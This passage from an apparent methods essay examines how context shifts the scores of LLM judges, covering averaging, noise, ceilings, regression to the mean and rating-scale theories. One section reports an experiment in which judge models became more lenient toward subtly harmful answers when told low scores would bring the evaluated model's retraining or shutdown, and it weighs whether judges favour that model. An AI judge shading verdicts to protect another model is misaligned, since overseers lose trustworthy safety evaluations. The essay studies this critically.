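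On one set of questions about common misconceptions, a classifier measured how strongly the second answer supported a particular wrong answer. Its average probability was 14.2% in the control condition, 9.0% after correct statements and 32.6% after wrong ones. Relative to the control, wrong statements had a larger effect than correct ones, adding 18.4 points compared with a reduction of 5.2. This is an effect on the target, so it isn't yet a context effect on the judge.

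To isolate the judge, the researchers had it rate the same final answer with and without the opinions in view. Let A₀ be the agent's second answer in the control condition, A₁ its answer after seeing the opinions p, and J the judge's rating. Then

J(A₁, p) − J(A₀, ∅) = [J(A₁, ∅) − J(A₀, ∅)] + [J(A₁, p) − J(A₁, ∅)].

The first bracket is the change in the answer, and the second is the effect of context on its rating. If A₀ gets 4.5, and A₁ gets 3.0 without the opinions and 3.6 with them, the total change is −0.9. A study that never rated A₁ without the opinions would report deflation, even though the opinions inflated the judge's rating by 0.6 and the score fell only because the answer got worse.

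Rating A₁ without the opinions is thus a proper neutral condition, and it could show the direction of the shift for each kind of opinion separately. The published summary doesn't show this because it gives each judge only one number, γ. When the opinions are all correct, the statistical model adds γ to the judge's tendency to give higher ratings. It subtracts γ when they are all wrong and assumes no effect when they are mixed. γ is therefore half the gap between the all-correct and all-wrong conditions. The model has no term for a common shift, so γ can't show whether a judge lowers every rating equally whenever it sees opinions.

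The sign of γ shows the direction of the gap. On the misconception questions, γ was +0.64 for Mistral-7B, which gave relatively higher ratings beside correct opinions. It was −0.33 for Gemma-2-9B and −0.17 for GPT-5.4-mini, which gave relatively lower ones. By Bless and Schwarz's definition, the first is assimilation and the other two are contrast, but we can't tell whether the correct opinions, the wrong ones or both moved the ratings. Averaging the difference between each answer's two ratings, separately for correct, wrong and mixed opinions, would show this without new experiments.

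### Notices about what the verdict will cause

Gupta and colleagues' experiment has a neutral condition, but its contexts can't be ranked from low to high. The judges labelled answers safe or unsafe after a one-line system prompt, with or without a notice. One notice said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be shut down, and a third that models with high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users. The table shows how often three judges gave the label "unsafe" to a set of subtly harmful answers to prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark.

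| Judge | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Every notice made every judge more lenient on these answers, which is inflation when the scale measures safety. A dose-response test is possible here too, because permanent shutdown is a worse outcome than retraining. Gupta and colleagues predicted that the shutdown notice would produce more leniency, but the average fall was 4.3 points with that notice and 6.4 with the retraining notice. They also expected the deployment notice to make the judges stricter, and they call the opposite result a paradox.

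The results would make sense if the judges favour the model under evaluation, because a lenient verdict helps that model in all three cases. Another explanation is that any paragraph headed "important context" makes judges more lenient, whatever it describes. The experiment has no harmless notice, such as one saying that the verdicts will be stored in an archive, so it can't separate the effect of seeing a notice from the effect of the consequences described in it. A notice promising extra funding to models with low scores would test the first explanation, since a judge that favours the model should then become stricter.

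The leniency is also less general than it appears in the table. Across all four kinds of answer to the HarmBench prompts, the judges were more lenient with a notice than with the neutral prompt in 30 of 36 comparisons and stricter in 3. On a second safety benchmark, WildGuard, they were more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13. For each judge and kind of answer, all three notices are compared with the same set of neutral verdicts, so an unusually strict neutral run would make the judge look lenient under all three.

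On ordinary questions, the notices made the judges more likely to call answers that refused to help unsafe. DeepSeek-V3 called 55.0% of these refusals unsafe without a notice, 63.8% with the retraining notice and 66.3% with the shutdown notice. The rate rose for all three judges after all three notices, although DeepSeek-R1 judged only about ten refusals per condition. A simple tendency to protect the model would not produce this increase.

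Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any sign that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. But their search terms included common words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". It is very unlikely that thousands of discussions of dangerous chemicals and other harms never used any of them, so the search may not have read the reasoning correctly. Running it on a few passages known to contain those words would quickly test this.

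## What averages over items and models conceal

Some of the studies described so far report only the average size of a shift, and others average signed shifts over items that may have moved in opposite directions. Suppose an AI judge gives each of 100 essays a score out of 10, first reading the essay alone and then reading it after an excellent one. In the second condition, 50 scores are one point higher and 50 are one point lower. The pass mark is 6, so the ten essays that rise from 5 to 6 now pass, and the ten that fall from 6 to 5 now fail.

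| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean shift | 0 | Did the context raise or lower scores overall? |
| Mean absolute shift | 1 point | How far did a typical score move? |
| Flip rate | 20% | How many verdicts changed? |
| Change in pass rate | 0 | Did more essays pass? |

A college using this judge would admit the same number of students either way, but 20 of them would get a different result.

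Shifts can also cancel between tasks. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, collected 702,000 judgments from three models that return a choice or a score without written reasoning. One of them, Clef Flash, compared pairs of texts labelled A and B. Labelling a text B instead of A lowered its probability of winning by 8.6 percentage points for humor and 4.7 for helpfulness, but raised it by 8.2 for summaries. The plain average is a drop of 1.7 points, which understates the drops for humor and helpfulness and has the wrong sign for summaries. Averaging over models can hide shifts in the same way. Across Lee's four models, the recycling yard raised the necklace's price by a geometric average of 9%, although one price hardly changed, one fell by 36% and two rose by about half.

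Whether shifts cancel in an average also depends on what a positive score means. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested the decoy effect, in which people choose a product more often when a clearly worse version of it is also offered. Their score is the share of choices going to that product with the decoy minus the share without it. The model Flan-T5 scored −0.18 when the decoy resembled the more expensive of two products and +0.20 when it resembled the cheaper one. Unless Flan-T5 switched to the decoy itself, both decoys pushed it toward the cheaper product, yet the two scores average to +0.01, which looks like no effect.

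### How random variation inflates absolute shifts

Suppose context has no effect on a judge, but its scores for the same essay vary from run to run with a standard deviation of s. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of s√2. If the variation is roughly normal, the mean absolute difference is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. With s = 1, the mean absolute shift would be 1.13 points even though context has no effect. Averaging ten runs per condition reduces this to 0.36. A signed mean largely avoids this problem.

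Flip rates have the same problem. A verdict that passes with probability p differs between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. Noise also pulls the ratio of two absolute shifts toward 1, because it adds to both. This may partly explain why Temkit's asymmetry ratio is about 2.1 when calculated from average shifts but only 1.52 when calculated from absolute ones.

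A second neutral run shows how much of an absolute shift is noise. Let A be the mean absolute difference between the context run and a neutral run, and R the same difference between two neutral runs. If scores vary equally in both conditions, the average size of the true shifts lies between A − R and A. Subtracting R usually removes too much. If every true shift is one point up or down and the error in each measured shift has a standard deviation of 1, A is about 1.17 and R about 0.80, so subtracting gives 0.37 when the true average is 1.

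Squares work better because the variances of independent errors add. With x for an item's score in context and b₁ and b₂ for its two neutral scores,

mean squared true shift = mean of (x − b₁)² − mean of (b₂ − b₁)².

In the example this is 2 − 1 = 1, and its square root gives the correct answer of one point. If the context also makes scores more variable, the experimenter needs a second run in context as well. The average of (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂) over items then estimates the mean squared shift without assuming that scores are equally noisy with and without the context.

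Agrawal and Mamidi repeated every unchanged request four times, so their shifts can be compared with noise. In one test, a note told the judge to give an edited headline the highest rating for humor, and the control was a harmless note of similar length. The model Jev's ratings changed by −0.10 points on average on a 100-point scale, with an interval that included zero. The mean absolute change was 2.45 points, compared with 1.09 for repeats of an unchanged request. If the notes didn't alter the noise, the average size of the true shifts was between 1.36 and 2.45 points, so the instruction moved individual ratings without raising them overall.

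When Jev was asked, in a similar note, to choose the second of two humorous texts, its flip rate was 2.9%. The rate was 3.2% when Jev simply got the same request again, so the 2.9% may not reflect any effect of the note. Switching which text previous readers had supposedly preferred changed 40.4% of the choices of a third model, Perplexity Decider, compared with only 0.08% on repeats.

### A normalised bias score

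Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used a single formula for 30 biases. Each of their 30,000 tests has two versions, usually a control and a version meant to elicit the bias, and a model picks one option on a 7- or 11-point scale in each. With a₁ and a₂ for the two answers, y₁ and y₂ for reference values, and Δ for the difference between an answer and its reference value, the score is

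m = k(|Δ₁| − |Δ₂|)/max(|Δ₁|, |Δ₂|).

The factor k is +1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. In most tests the reference values are zero, so the formula becomes k(a₁ − a₂)/max(a₁, a₂). The table shows some possible answers on the 7-point scale with k = 1.

| First answer | Second answer | Both reference values | Change in answer | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
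| 7 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | +3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | +4 | 0 |

A three-point fall and a one-point fall can both score 0.50, because m measures the change relative to the larger answer. With a reference value of 4, a three-point rise also scores 0.50, and a four-point rise scores zero. So readers can't tell from m how far an answer moved or, when the reference value lies inside the scale, in which direction.

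Malberg and colleagues also scored a model that picked options at random. Its signed average was about zero, as it should be, but its average absolute score was 0.54, while the 20 real models ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. By the absolute measure, then, random guessing is more biased than any of the real models. Its absolute score is roughly what the formula predicts, since two random answers on the 7-point scale with zero reference values have an average absolute m of 0.43.

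The real models ran at temperature zero, where repeated runs tend to give the same answer, so running the control again would show little about noise. Some of the models' 0.32 to 0.41 may still come from arbitrary effects of wording. Comparing the control with a rewording that keeps its meaning would give a more useful estimate of the noise.

Another common summary counts only answers that fit a bias. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) found such answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases across 45 models. A low rate could mean that the manipulation doesn't affect a model's answers or that it shifts them in the opposite direction.

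### Signed and absolute scores as reasoning grows

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, analysed both signed and absolute scores to see whether longer reasoning reduces bias. The study used 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests, five for each of six biases, with seven models from four families. Each model answered each version ten times. The reasoning models had thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, although two of them had no option to turn thinking off. The study made 12,350 calls in total.

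The token limits poorly predicted how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 tokens on average at the highest limit, GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. Kraishan therefore related the scores to the number of tokens each model actually used.

The score is

s = k(μ_T − μ_C)/(n − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers to the treatment and control versions and n is the number of options. Unlike m, it depends only on how far the answer moved, so a fall from 6 to 3 counts three times as much as a fall from 2 to 1. A positive s is supposed to mean a shift in the direction of the human bias. The table gives the change in each score when the number of reasoning tokens doubles.

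| Model | Absolute score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.003 (p = .259) | −0.006 (p = .018) |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.008 (p = .018) | −0.010 (p = .010) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.003 (p = .958) | −0.018 (p = .776) |
| Qwen3 | −0.066 (p = .213) | +0.093 (p = .075) |

Claude's signed score suggests that reasoning moved its answers, although its absolute score suggests no effect. GPT-5.1's signed score fell with reasoning. Every model's average was already negative, so the fall took GPT-5.1 further from zero and raised its absolute score. Someone who saw only that the signed score fell, and not that it started below zero, might conclude that reasoning reduced human-like bias.

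Together, the two slopes show roughly where the change happened. If no item's score changes sign, the contribution from items with negative scores equals half the difference between the slopes. These items account for about three-quarters of Claude's fall and nine-tenths of GPT-5.1's. The evidence is modest, since three of the eight slopes have p-values between .01 and .02 and the rest are not significant. If reasoning made answers less consistent, noise alone could also raise the absolute score. Kraishan could check this by comparing two halves of each set of ten control answers.

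Reasoning models were no less biased overall than models without reasoning. Their absolute scores were 0.031 higher, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The signed averages for each bias were +0.163 for anchoring, −0.035 for availability, −0.070 for escalation of commitment, −0.139 for confirmation bias, −0.336 for framing and −0.586 for loss aversion. The plain average of the six is −0.17, although every model's anchoring score was positive. More than half of the total comes from the five loss aversion items.

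Kraishan concludes that the framing effect is reversed in these models and that three other biases tend toward reversal. A difference between the scoring formulas may be a simpler explanation. Malberg and colleagues' simplified score subtracts the second answer from the first, while Kraishan's subtracts the control from the treatment. Suppose a vivid example raises a model's estimate of an event's likelihood from option 4 to option 6 on the 11-point scale. Malberg and colleagues' formula gives a positive bias only if k is −1, but with that k, Kraishan's gives −0.2. If Kraishan's program used the benchmark's k unchanged, most of the apparent reversals would be ordinary human-like biases. Anchoring could be an exception if its test measures distance from the anchor.

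Malberg and colleagues' 20 models averaged +0.41 for framing and +0.33 for loss aversion, which fits this explanation. But Kraishan says positive scores always mean the human direction, so the program may have allowed for the difference, and the newer models may really behave differently. The released data would settle this by showing whether negative wording lowered or raised ratings. An absolute score could not, because it would be the same in both cases.

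The control versions aren't always neutral baselines either. The framing test compares positive with negative wording, so it measures only the gap between the two. The loss aversion test offers the same sure gain and gamble in both versions but swaps their positions. A model that always prefers the same option gets a score far from zero, even though its preference didn't change.

### Ceilings and floors

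Suppose a judge scores 100 answers out of 5 in a neutral context, giving 60 of them a 5 and 40 a 4, for an average of 4.6. A high context would add one point to every score if there were room, and a low context subtracts one. The 5s can't rise, so the average shifts by +0.4 in the high context and −1.0 in the low one. The judge seems to deflate scores far more than it inflates them, but the difference comes entirely from the scale's upper limit. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing targets with neutral scores near the middle of the scale. They should at least report how many targets have neutral scores at the top or bottom.

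In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment with failing prior scores, scores dropped 0.21 points less for each point that the neutral score was below the maximum (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41). Assimilation would produce this pattern even without a ceiling, because a lower neutral score is closer to the prior scores, which averaged about 2. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because the interval for an adjusted version of the estimate includes zero.

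Some judges avoid the lowest score, which in effect raises the bottom of their scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) used two judges to score how far AI models encourage users to form one-sided emotional bonds with them. In the control conversations, one judge's scores averaged 0.289, while the other rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.207. The average over all conversations was 0.31 points above the control average with the first judge but only 0.05 with the second, and some effects changed sign. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so a check of rankings alone would have missed the problem.

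### Sorting items by a noisy baseline

Suppose 100 essays all deserve a 6, context has no effect, and every run gives each essay a 5 or a 7 with equal probability. An analyst groups the essays by their scores in a single neutral run. Both groups will average 6 in context, so scores will appear inflated for the essays that first got a 5 and deflated for those that first got a 7. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes the same effect, *regression to the mean*, in students: those who get high midterm marks by luck tend to get lower final marks.

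If true neutral scores have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each baseline averages n runs, an essay with a measured baseline of b will appear to shift by

−(1 − r)(b − μ), where r = τ²/(τ² + s²/n).

Suppose essays' true scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores for the same essay also vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1. An essay that got an 8 in one neutral run will then seem to fall by an average of one point when the judge scores it again in context, even if the context has no effect. If the 8 is an average of ten runs, the false fall is 0.18 points. The analyst can remove it by sorting the essays by one set of neutral runs and measuring the shifts from another.

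The same mistake can make scores appear to assimilate when the context is a number. Suppose the judge is shown another grader's score of 6 for one of these essays. If the judge's neutral run gave a 7, the 6 counts as low, and the apparent fall in the judge's score looks like a move toward it. If the neutral run gave a 5, the 6 counts as high, and the apparent rise also looks like assimilation. Using a separate neutral run to label the context prevents this.

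Regression to the mean shifts the average of items selected by their baseline scores, not the average over all items. Jhang asked models to estimate an outcome's probability before and after learning that it had happened, telling them the second time to set the outcome aside. Three models gave lower estimates the second time, and Jhang mentions reliance on noisy earlier ratings as a possible influence. But the average includes both outcomes of each situation, not just those with high first estimates, so such noise can't easily explain the drop.

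### Averaging ratios

Suppose a context raises a model's price for a mug from $10 to $30 and lowers its price for a table from $1,000 to $900. The average price falls from $505 to $465, a ratio of 0.92. The ratios for the two items are 3 and 0.9, which average 1.95. The context therefore looks deflationary by the ratio of average prices and inflationary by the average of the price ratios.

The ratio of averages is right for a shopkeeper who sells one of each item and wants to know the total revenue, but the table's price almost entirely determines the result. The average of ratios weights both items equally but favours increases. If one price doubles and another halves, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Dividing the neutral prices by the context prices instead also gives 1.25, so each condition appears to inflate prices relative to the other. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction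 because it is 1 in both directions. For the mug and table it is 1.64, a fair summary of the typical proportional change, but it still hides the fall in the table's price.

### The minimum to report

A report should give each item's shift from the baseline, at least in a data file, and summarise these shifts separately for each model and each direction of context. The table shows an invented example with two judges and 100 items.

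| Judge | Context | Mean shift (95% interval) | Items up / down | Mean absolute shift | Same, between two neutral runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | +0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) | 62 / 14 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A | Low | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) | 38 / 38 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | High | −0.6 (−0.8 to −0.4) | 14 / 62 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | Low | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) | 38 / 38 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Averaging the two judges would give zero for both contexts. Even studies that collect the data needed to tell inflation from deflation may not report the two separately. Agrawal and Mamidi had a control in which readers' opinions were "Not provided", but their main table gives only the gap between scores under favourable and unfavourable opinions, such as 21.2 points for Perplexity Decider's humor ratings. The separate shifts are in their electronic results.

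The confidence intervals should come from resampling items, not runs. The analyst draws 100 items at random with replacement, keeps all of each item's runs, recalculates the mean shift and repeats this a few thousand times. Suppose a study scores 20 essays 100 times each per condition, and the standard deviation is 1 both for the true shift across essays and for an essay's scores across runs. The standard error of the mean shift is about 0.23, but an analyst who counts only the variation between runs will get 0.03. Related items should also be resampled together. Agrawal and Mamidi's 1,500 pairs of summaries came from only 540 posts, so they grouped the pairs by post when calculating uncertainty.

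Kraishan's results show how much the number of items matters. Loss aversion has a larger average than framing, but its five items disagree, so its interval runs from −0.914 to +0.031, compared with −0.403 to −0.245 for framing. Testing more models on the same five items wouldn't solve this. Some common significance tests assume many independent items and overstate significance when there are only five, so Kraishan based the test for each bias on its five item averages.

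More items don't make up for having only one judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that part of the error in a benchmark score comes from how a particular judge reacts to a particular system, and only adding judges reduces that part. An interval computed by resampling items for one judge therefore applies only to how that judge would behave on similar items.

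## Three readings of a shifted score: changed estimate, changed scale, or evidence used

Suppose an AI judge rates how expensive a handmade mug is. It gives the mug 5.5 out of 10 after seeing a varied set of mugs and 7 after seeing mostly cheap ones. With enough items and runs, an experimenter can be confident that the cheap mugs inflated the score, but there are still three ways to read that inflation. In a *changed estimate*, the judge thinks the mug is worth more than it did before, for no good reason. In a *changed scale*, the judge thinks the mug is worth the same as before, but a mug no longer has to be worth as much to get a 7. In *evidence used*, the judge draws on real information about the mug in the context, so 7 may be the better score.

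Write q(t, c) for the judge's estimate of target t in context c, and g_c for the rule that turns estimates into scores in that context. With c₀ for the neutral context and g₀ for the rule there, the shift is

s = [g₀(q(t, c)) − g₀(q(t, c₀))] + [g_c(q(t, c)) − g₀(q(t, c))].

The first bracket is the effect of a changed estimate, and the second that of a changed scale. Whether a changed estimate is a mistake or a proper use of evidence depends on facts outside the judge, such as how often expensive mugs appear among cheap ones. Nobody can observe q directly in a language model, and a model may not have a single estimate behind all its answers. But the three readings predict different results when the experimenter changes the question or how contexts are paired with targets.

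### The same estimate on a different scale

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory* in *Category judgment* (1965). It says that the category people give an item depends on where the item lies in the range of items they have in mind, and on how many of those items rank below it. For an item of value x in a set of n items,

J = wR + (1 − w)F, where R = (x − min)/(max − min) and F = (rank − 1)/(n − 1).

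Here min and max are the lowest and highest values in the set, rank counts up from the lowest, and w is the weight on the range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the score is 1 + 9J. The table shows a mug worth $60 in three sets of seven, with w = 0.5.

| Values of the mugs | R | F | J | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cheap: $20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 60, 100 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 7.0 |
| Evenly spread: $20, 33, 47, 60, 73, 87, 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
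| Mostly expensive: $20, 60, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 4.0 |

In this example, the judge correctly estimates the mug's value at $60 in every case. Its scores still show contrast on both sides of the baseline, because the mug ranks higher among cheap mugs than among expensive ones. The score also depends on the range, so replacing the $100 mug in the evenly spread set with a $180 one lowers R to 0.25 and the score to about 4.4. Threshold priming, in which language models rated passages lower after good passages than after poor ones, could come from this kind of scale use, without any change in the models' estimates of the passages' relevance.

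Monica Biernat and Melvin Manis studied a similar effect in judgments of social groups. In their *shifting standards* model, people judge a member of a group against what they expect of that group. "Tall" means fewer inches for a woman than for a man, so someone might give a woman of 5 feet 9 and a man of 6 feet 2 the same 6 out of 7 for height. So two people can get the same rating even when the rater estimates their heights differently. Asking for heights in inches reveals the difference, because an inch is the same length for everyone.

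Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that even units like these can shift. According to their *scale distortion* theory, an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their impression of the target. Someone who has just thought about a 20-pound raccoon may find 1,000 pounds enormous, and so give a giraffe a lower number of pounds while picturing the same giraffe. This is assimilation, because the number moves toward the anchor, but it results from a contrast in how large the numbers on the scale seem. A changed scale can therefore shift answers either toward the anchor or away from it.

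*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports evidence against this theory. Participants' estimates moved toward the matching anchors even after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, and the number they had considered just before the estimate made little difference. If anchors worked by distorting the scale, those later numbers should have distorted it again.

### Asking in dollars, or for a ranking

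The natural test is to ask for the same judgment in several forms.

| Reading | Points | Dollars | Rank among items outside the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed estimate, justified or not | Shifts | Shifts | Shifts |
| Changed use of the points scale | Shifts | No shift | No shift |
| Changed use of both scales | Shifts | Shifts | No shift |

Each form of the question needs its own neutral baseline and its own conversations, because a judge that has just answered "$60" may choose a points score to match. For ranking, the items the judge compares with the mug must also appear in the prompt, where the context can affect them too. If the cheap mugs make everything look more valuable, the ranking stays the same even though the estimates have changed. A changed rank is therefore good evidence of a changed estimate, but an unchanged rank is weaker evidence of a changed scale.

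Lee's necklace prices were in dollars, and the photographs contained no dollar amounts that could distort that scale. The higher prices for formal dress therefore more likely reflect a changed estimate than a changed scale, whether or not the estimate was justified. GPT-4.1's scores after a low prior score are harder to interpret because the prior score was on the same scale.

A change of scale should also give equal new scores to items the judge values equally. Suppose the judge values a mug and a bowl equally and scores both 5.5 in the neutral context. If the mug rises to 7 after a set of cheap mugs while the bowl stays at 5.5, a single change of scale can't explain the difference. The judge might, however, be using separate scales for mugs and bowls, as in the shifting standards model.

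### Harsher votes on unchanged models

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's absolute and relative judgments. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The analysis covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

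For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share also rose over time for the same voter, and voters who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share fell in 2023, when few people were voting, but had no trend in 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes.

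Harsher verdicts with a stable ranking look like a changed scale, but they don't establish one. Chen and colleagues describe a voter as rejecting both answers when

max(q_a, q_b) < r,

where q_a and q_b are the perceived qualities of the answers and r is the voter's threshold. More rejections could come from a higher threshold, which is a changed scale, or from voters who look more closely and notice more flaws, which is a changed estimate. If closer scrutiny lowers both answers equally, the stronger model still wins just as often. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the votes can't separate these explanations and suggest testing people with answers that contain known flaws. If voters came to notice more of the flaws, they would be looking more closely.

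The models stayed the same, but visitors wrote new prompts, so the answers changed. Harder prompts could produce more bad answers. But the rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts with a single exchange, so prompt difficulty probably explains only part of it.

The previous pair of models a voter saw had almost no effect on how often they voted "both are bad". For each 100 rating points by which the better model in that pair was stronger, the share of these votes changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −0.29 to +0.07. Even a model 400 rating points stronger, which would win about ten times as often as it lost, would add at most 0.3 percentage points, less than the long-term rise adds in a week. This differs from threshold priming, perhaps because the passages there all answered the same query, while a voter's next prompt is usually about something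 else.

Nearly all the models also shared the long-term rise, which was significant for 17 of the 18 with enough votes and averaged 1.40 points a month across the 18. The average fell to 0.19 when the analysis subtracted, for each model, the monthly changes estimated from pairs that didn't include it. An experimenter can do something similar for an AI judge by having it score a fixed set of reference items in each context and subtracting their average shift from the target's. This removes the effect the context has on every item, whether it changes the scale or the estimates, and leaves the effect specific to the target.

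### Separating severity from quality

*Rasch models*, which researchers in education use to compare examiners, give a rater's severity and an item's quality separate terms. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied them to language models that answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. For comment n, question i, rater j and answer category k, the model is

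log(p_k/p_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k,

where p_k is the probability of choosing category k. The comment's hatefulness is θ, and δ is how hateful a comment must be before raters agree with the question. The rater's *severity* is α, which in this model means reluctance to call something hateful. The last term, τ_k, is the threshold for moving up to category k.

With the comment and question terms fixed at values from human ratings, all nine main language models had lower severity than the median human, so they called comments hateful more readily. Sachdeva and Boudol then reversed the order of the questions, putting the one about genocide first and the one about sentiment last. Severity rose in most models, significantly in four. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a more hateful category over the one just below it fell by a factor of 1.84.

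The comments were the same in both orders, but this doesn't show that only the scale changed. A factor of 1.84 corresponds to a rise of 0.61 in severity, α_j. Since the formula contains only the difference θ_n − α_j, lowering the hatefulness of every comment, θ_n, by 0.61 would predict exactly the same answers. The analysis attributes the change to severity because it holds the comment scores fixed. There is also no evidence here that the original order was neutral, so the reversal shows only that the two orders differ. Asking each question in a separate prompt, which Sachdeva and Boudol also did, is a more natural baseline for both orders.

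A Rasch model becomes more informative if the context can affect each term separately. For a judge that answers one question about each target, this gives

log(p_k/p_{k−1}) = θ_n − α_c − τ_{k,c} − μ_{n,c}.

A change in α_c alone doesn't show whether the scale or the estimate changed. A change in the thresholds τ_{k,c}, such as a new reluctance to use the top category, suggests that the scale changed. A change in μ_{n,c} affects particular targets, and it suggests that the estimates changed if other targets with the same neutral score didn't move. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a term like μ_{n,c} for the group that a comment attacked. All nine models labelled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their general severity predicted, while most did so less readily for comments about gay people. A single severity setting for each model couldn't produce that pattern.

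### Opposite effects from one earlier item

An earlier item can also cause two shifts at once, one through its quality and one through the score it received. Pegors, Mattar and colleagues (2015) found both in people in *Simultaneous perceptual and response biases on sequential face attractiveness judgments*. Ratings moved toward the rater's previous rating (assimilation) and away from the attractiveness of the previous face (contrast). The two effects are hard to separate because attractive faces usually get high ratings.

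Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, separated them with a regression. In their first experiment, 25 women rated 80 male faces twice on a scale from 1 to 8. A different group had already rated the faces, and their average ratings served as a measure of each face's attractiveness. With R_t for the woman's rating on trial t and S_t for the other group's average,

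R_t = β₀ + β₁S_t + β₂R_{t−1} + β₃S_{t−1} + error.

On average, a face was rated higher when the previous face had received a higher rating than usual for its attractiveness (β₂ = +0.21 in standardised units), and lower when the previous face was more attractive but had received the same rating (β₃ = −0.11).

In the original units, β₁ averaged 1.094, β₂ 0.213 and β₃ −0.226. A previous face that is one point more attractive gets a rating about 1.094 points higher, which raises the next rating by 0.213 × 1.094 = 0.233. The extra point of attractiveness also directly lowers the next rating by 0.226. The two effects almost exactly cancel, so a study that recorded only which faces came before would have found almost no effect.

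Such close cancellation also suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose the previous face and rating have no influence at all, but each woman's generosity drifts slowly during the session. Let u_t be her generosity on trial t, and let a fraction ρ of it carry over to the next trial:

R_t = a + bS_t + u_t and u_t = ρu_{t−1} + noise.

Replacing u_{t−1} with R_{t−1} − a − bS_{t−1} gives

R_t = a(1 − ρ) + bS_t + ρR_{t−1} − ρbS_{t−1} + noise.

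The regression will then show assimilation to the previous rating and contrast with the previous face, with β₃ equal to −β₁β₂. Using the average coefficients, −β₁β₂ is −0.233, close to the actual β₃ of −0.226. A slowly changing scale could therefore account for both effects in this experiment.

Drifting generosity can't account for the contrast in other designs. Huang and colleagues describe a study in which Pegors and colleagues had people alternate between rating a person's attractiveness and rating how dark the person's hair was. Drifting generosity would connect an attractiveness rating with the previous hair rating, but it has no reason to produce contrast with the previous face's attractiveness, which the person hadn't just rated. That contrast still appeared, and showing the previous face for longer strengthened it but did not strengthen the assimilation.

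Kramer and Pustelnik, in *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments*, tested each influence alone, with 62 participants. When people looked at one face for three seconds without rating it and then rated another, each extra point of attractiveness in the first face lowered the second rating by 0.14 points. When people selected an assigned number and then rated a face, each extra point in the number raised the rating by only 0.02 points (p = .051). Contrast with the previous face therefore has better support than assimilation to the previous rating. But selecting an assigned number isn't the same as forming an opinion, so a person's own earlier rating might still have an influence. Kramer and Pustelnik also mention studies that found assimilation to the previous picture rather than contrast, mostly after shorter viewing times.

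An experimenter can separate the influence of an earlier score from that of the earlier item's quality more easily in an AI judge, by writing the history of items and scores it sees. Suppose a high earlier score raises the next score by 0.3 and a good earlier item lowers it by 0.3, with equal and opposite effects for a low score and a bad item.

| | High earlier score | Low earlier score |
|---|---|---|
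| **Good earlier item** | 0 | −0.6 |
| **Bad earlier item** | +0.6 | 0 |

If the history contains only correct scores, as Temkit's did, the experiment covers only the two combinations without a shift, and the judge looks immune to context. The other two combinations reveal both effects, but they also give the judge new information. A score of 4 for a good essay suggests strict marking, so a judge that then marks the next essay strictly may have inferred the standard correctly.

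### When moving toward the context is correct

A formal setting may also be real evidence of a necklace's value. Suppose 10% of the gold-tone necklaces on a resale site are worth $200 and the rest $20, and nobody can tell which are which by looking at the chain alone. Sellers photograph 60% of the expensive ones on someone in formal dress, but only 20% of the cheap ones. Among 1,000 necklaces, the counts are as follows:

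| Photograph | Worth $200 | Worth $20 | Average value |
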